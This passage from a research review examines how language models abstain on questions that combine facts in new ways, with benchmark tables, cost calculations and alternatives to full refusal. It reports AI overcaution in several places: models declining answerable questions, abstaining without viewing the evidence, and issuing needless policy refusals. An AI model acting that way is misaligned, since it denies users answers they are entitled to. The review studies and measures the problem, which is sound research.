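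Abstention increased most on the two kinds of query used to compute the ranking, questions nobody can answer and questions with a false premise, and much less on questions that were subjective or lacked context. Training on a few rewritten examples therefore didn't just make the models decline everything. But no model can answer the 300 queries, so the ranking identifies examples that affect abstention on unanswerable questions. It wasn't designed to find examples that affect abstention on answerable combinations a particular model gets wrong.

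### Training on matched combinations

None of these methods records whether a training question combines its facts in a familiar way. Researchers could add this information by training a small model from scratch on controlled text, as Karmim and colleagues did with text about invented people. After checking that the model reliably knows each fact, the researchers would ask it questions that combine those facts, some in pairings that occurred in training and some in new pairings.

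If researchers label training questions only by whether the model answers them correctly, the model could learn to abstain on every new combination. Suppose it correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions with familiar combinations and 400 of 1,000 with new ones. Abstaining on every new combination would match 75% of the labels, but the model would needlessly refuse 400 questions. To prevent this, researchers could train it on 100 questions it gets right and 100 it gets wrong from each group. Novelty would then not predict the correct label, so the model would have to rely on some other sign that it was about to fail. Each fact should also appear equally often in questions to answer and questions to decline, or the model could learn to abstain whenever it sees certain names.

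Balancing the examples hides the fact that new combinations fail more often, so the researchers would need to use a realistic mixture of questions to set the final threshold for abstaining.

A harder problem is that the training itself may teach the model to combine facts, as Yu and colleagues' reinforcement learning did to some extent. Many questions labelled "I don't know" before such training would then have the wrong label. A reward like KARL's would adjust as the model improved, provided the model still attempted some of these questions. The final test would have to use pairings that appeared in neither stage of training.

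Because the researchers would know which facts the model had learned, they could also reward it for giving the right reason for abstaining, as Abstain-R1 does. If a fact is missing, the model should identify it so the user or a search tool can supply it. If the model has learned both facts but can't combine them immediately, it should reason longer before abstaining.

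## Whether learned abstention carries over, and what it costs

A developer can train a model on only a small fraction of the questions it should decline. The training is useful if the model then declines the rest but still answers questions that only resemble them. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) measured both effects with a benchmark called SELECT. They instructed or trained models to avoid a harmless subject, such as rivers, and then asked about related subjects. Because the subjects are harmless, ordinary safety training is unlikely to explain the refusals.

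### Declining a subject and sparing its neighbours

The subjects come from YAGO, a public database of things and the relations between them. They form a tree, in which the Nile comes under rivers and rivers under water bodies. For a target subject $c$, let $D(c)$ be the narrower subjects below it and $N(c)$ its neighbours, meaning the broader subjects above it and the others on its own branch and level. Then

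$$\text{generalization}=\frac{\text{questions about } D(c) \text{ declined}}{\text{questions about } D(c)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{\text{questions about } N(c) \text{ answered}}{\text{questions about } N(c)}.$$

A model that has to avoid questions about rivers should decline those about the Nile but answer those about oceans. A model that declines every question scores 100% on generalization but 0% on specificity.

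SELECT also has 156 combinations of subjects. A model that has to avoid "water bodies in England" should decline questions about rivers in London but still answer questions about water bodies in Africa or about England in general.

Vasisht and colleagues compared five methods. Two use only a prompt, either an instruction alone or an instruction with six worked examples. Activation steering pushes the model towards refusal when its activations suggest that a question is about the target. Fine-tuning trains the model on sample replies, and a further stage called DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. These are averages over the four open models that they tested with every method:

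| Method | Single subjects: generalization | Single subjects: specificity | Combinations: generalization | Combinations: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 54% | 79% | 65% | 63% |
| Instruction with examples | 72% | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| Activation steering | 61% | 86% | 73% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 69% | 90% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 46% | 85% | 60% | 69% |

Every method had lower specificity for combinations than for single subjects. After fine-tuning, the models wrongly declined about half of the questions about neighbouring combinations. GPT-4o, which the researchers could only prompt, wrongly declined fewer, but its specificity with worked examples still fell from 95% for single subjects to 76% for combinations.

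Neighbouring combinations often share a part with the target, so a model that reacts to either part alone will decline too many questions. Some apparent errors may come from the tree, where "novels about people" and "books about creative people" are separate neighbours even though a question on a novel about a painter belongs to both.

Fine-tuning generalized best on average, but its training data already included questions about narrower subjects, so that result isn't purely transfer. Missing knowledge, such as not knowing that the Nile is a river, could explain only about 35% of the models' failures to generalize.

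The models in SELECT could have answered most of these questions, so the benchmark measures how a rule to decline certain subjects generalises, not how well models recognise what they don't know. But if "I don't know" generalises in a similar way, training a model to decline a few combinations it gets wrong could also make it decline related ones it gets right.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

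In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested abstention that doesn't depend on a rule about subjects. They ran 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, and others have a false premise or leave out essential information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

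Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on a dataset of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining. They were worse even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training improves accuracy. When the researchers removed the background information from a maths problem, the reasoning models often invented it. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

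Training that rewards only correct answers may be the cause. In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention got worse after the stage that used such rewards. But the 24% comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025 or earlier, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt listing reasons to abstain increased abstention, with little increase in unwarranted abstention. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of prompt did much more harm with GPT-5.1. On a fact-checking dataset where the evidence is sometimes insufficient, abstention rose from 32% to 84% and accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. On multi-hop questions with passages supplied, the same prompt raised abstention only from 0.1% to 2%. Developers therefore can't assume an instruction that works on one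 kind of question will have the same effect on new combinations of concepts.

Another difficulty is how benchmarks label questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench to test a model trained to abstain, and notes that the benchmark sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. If a model declines an answerable question that it can't solve, the benchmark counts this as a mistake. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly objects that existing categories of unanswerable questions are the same for every model and don't explain why a particular model can't answer.

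### Results for 2026 models

In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answer questions about how land has changed, using tools to examine satellite images. Twelve questions don't come with enough evidence, and each model tried them three times. Recognition questions do have an answer, so the benchmark counts abstention on them as wrong. Some of the results were:

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions | Share of those abstentions made without viewing an image |
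|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 30% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 39% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% | |

GPT-6 Astra abstained every time the evidence was insufficient, but also in 39% of its attempts at recognition questions. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained almost as reliably when the evidence was insufficient but rarely did so on recognition questions, so the two behaviors don't have to go together. When the last three GPT models in the table abstained, they typically did so after two or three tool calls, whereas their attempts that ended in an answer took five to ten. We can't tell how often they would have answered correctly if they hadn't abstained, but in most cases they hadn't looked at the evidence.

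Developers' own reports mostly concern factual questions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. *Behold Mythos!* describes a similar contrast for Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, which could mean that the model knows more, abstains more, or both. OpenAI also says that Astra is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, but that result concerns its safety policy. None of these figures separates new combinations from familiar ones.

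### Ignorance and policy refusals

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, had models mark each reply as an answer, an admission of ignorance or a policy refusal. Their test has 867 questions with an answer and 213 without. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: "don't know" | Unanswerable: "don't know" | Policy refusals, all questions |
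|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 12% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B marked 725 of its 1,080 replies as policy refusals. At least 611 of these were on answerable questions, because the model said "don't know" to 99 of the unanswerable ones and only 114 others remained. At least 37 were on unanswerable questions, because the model attempted 148 answers and got 71 right, so its wrong answers account for at most 77 of those 114. If a benchmark counted every refusal as an admission of ignorance, the model's score on unanswerable questions would rise from 46% to at least 64%, and its abstention rate on answerable questions would rise from 12% to at least 83%. The model is small and may have picked the wrong label, but either way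 the refusals aren't evidence that it recognized what it didn't know.

Qwen3-8B has the opposite problem. It declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. Some of those abstentions may have been justified, since only 54% of the answers it gave were right.

Part of the test is meant to cover new combinations, using questions that join plausible elements in an unsupported relation. Mistral declined 85% of these, compared with 98% of questions about a single invented thing and all of those that left out necessary information. Llama 3 declined none of the combinations. But Qwen3.5 declined more of the combinations (93%) than of the questions about single invented things (87%), so models don't consistently do worse on combinations. The combinations also contain invented names. One question asks who won the Valewick Medal for a certain radio series, and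 a model could decline it because it has never encountered the medal.

The models may also have reacted to the style of the questions. A simple classifier that used only words and short strings of letters separated the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" were typical of the unanswerable ones.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the same multiple-choice question twice. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Both let the model abstain. If a model abstains more often on the second version, the wording of the question can't be the reason. Researchers could use the same design for new combinations, although it would test whether a model can reject the wrong answers, not whether it detects that the combination is new.

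### What abstaining on novelty alone would cost

Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries and abstains whenever a detector flags one as new. The detector flags 90% of new queries and 5% of familiar ones:

| Type of query | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New and unanswerable | 500 | 450 |
| New but answerable | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Familiar and answerable | 8,000 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,200 |

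Only 450 of the 2,200 abstentions, or about 20%, are on unanswerable queries. A better detector wouldn't help much. If $n$ is the share of queries that are new, $u$ the share of new queries that are unanswerable, $d$ the share of new queries flagged and $f$ the share of familiar ones flagged, then the share of abstentions on unanswerable queries is

$$\frac{d\,n\,u}{d\,n+f(1-n)}.$$

A perfect detector has $d=1$ and $f=0$, so this equals $u$, which is 25% in the example. The remaining 75% would be on new queries that have an answer.

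An abstention can also be justified because the model would have answered wrongly. Suppose the model would get 60% of the new answerable queries right and 95% of the familiar ones. Then 1,190 of the 2,200 abstentions are needless refusals and 1,010 prevent an error. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, abstaining on the flagged queries would lose the system 180 points if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but gain it 1,840 if the penalty is 3. If more time to reason raised accuracy on the new answerable queries to 90%, the needless refusals would increase to 1,595. The system would then lose 990 points with the lower penalty and gain 220 with the higher one.

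A detector could predict errors instead of novelty. Without abstention, the model would get 8,500 queries right and 1,500 wrong. If the detector flagged 90% of the errors and 5% of the right answers, it would cause 1,775 abstentions, and 76% of them would prevent an error. But detectors this accurate may not exist for new combinations. Somov and Tutubalina's system withheld most of the correct queries along with the wrong ones.

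Real models don't abstain on everything new, either. Many were selective in PhantomBench, but we can't infer from that how they would treat new combinations that have an answer.

### Alternatives to a full refusal

A system can also answer a flagged query with a caveat, so that the user still gets the answer but knows to check it. Researchers don't agree on how to score such replies. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test for models that interpret video, counts a hedged reply as an answer if it commits to one option. Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that express uncertainty or caveats as abstention. The same reply could therefore be scored as a failure to abstain in one study and a success in the other.

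A caveat helps only if the model adds it mainly to answers that are likely to be wrong. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts expressed during reasoning as abstentions, models also appeared to abstain on more questions that had an answer. The confidence a model gives after attempting a question, as in CALIBER, may be a better basis for caveats.

A partial answer suits a model that knows the relevant facts but can't combine them. Asked how many prime ministers took office between Austen's death and the opening of the Eiffel Tower, it could give both dates and explain that it can't count reliably. The evidence that such answers would be useful is indirect. In the two-hop experiments, models often recalled single facts that they couldn't combine, so they could have given useful partial answers. AbstentionBench counts partial answers as abstentions, so its scores don't show how often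 models give them or whether the parts are right. The parts may be wrong, since some abstaining replies in PhantomBench contained false statements.

Asking for clarification is best when the user has left something out, such as the dog's weight. Models can learn to identify what is missing, as Abstain-R1 did. But Liang and colleagues could measure this only on their own test, because earlier abstention benchmarks lack the reference explanations needed for grading. Clarification doesn't help if the query is complete but the model can't combine its parts.

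For new combinations that have an answer, reasoning before answering has the strongest evidence, since it recovered many of the failures on two-hop questions. AbstentionBench suggests that it can also make models less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable. If, among the 10,000 queries, reasoning raised accuracy on the 1,500 new answerable ones from 60% to 90% and lowered abstention on the 500 unanswerable ones from 50% to 26%, the user would get 450 more right answers and 120 more false ones. That is probably a good trade for trivia, but perhaps not for drug doses.

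Looking things up can supply a fact the model lacks, and low co-occurrence counts can trigger the search, as in QuCo-RAG. But a model may still answer when the search finds nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on FaithEval, using questions whose accompanying passages don't justify an answer, and it abstained on only 5% of them. They think that familiar names lead models to answer from memory instead of from the passages. Their remedy has four steps:

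1. Answer the question using the passages.
2. Replace the names in both with invented ones of the same type, so that a company remains a company, and ask again. Do this three times with different names.
3. Translate each new answer back into the original names.
4. Keep the original answer if at least two of the three translated answers agree with it, and otherwise abstain.

This raised abstention on FaithEval to 70%. On multi-hop questions with passages that did support an answer, the model abstained only 0.3% of the time and got 94% right. A rival method that judges whether the passages are sufficient abstained about as often on FaithEval (71%), but also on 14% of the multi-hop questions. On the fact-checking dataset, replacing names raised accuracy only from 63% to 66%.

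The method has to run the model four times instead of once. In the example of 10,000 queries, a system could limit the four runs and the search to the 2,200 queries that the novelty detector flags. The 1,750 flagged queries that have an answer would take longer, but the system wouldn't automatically decline them.
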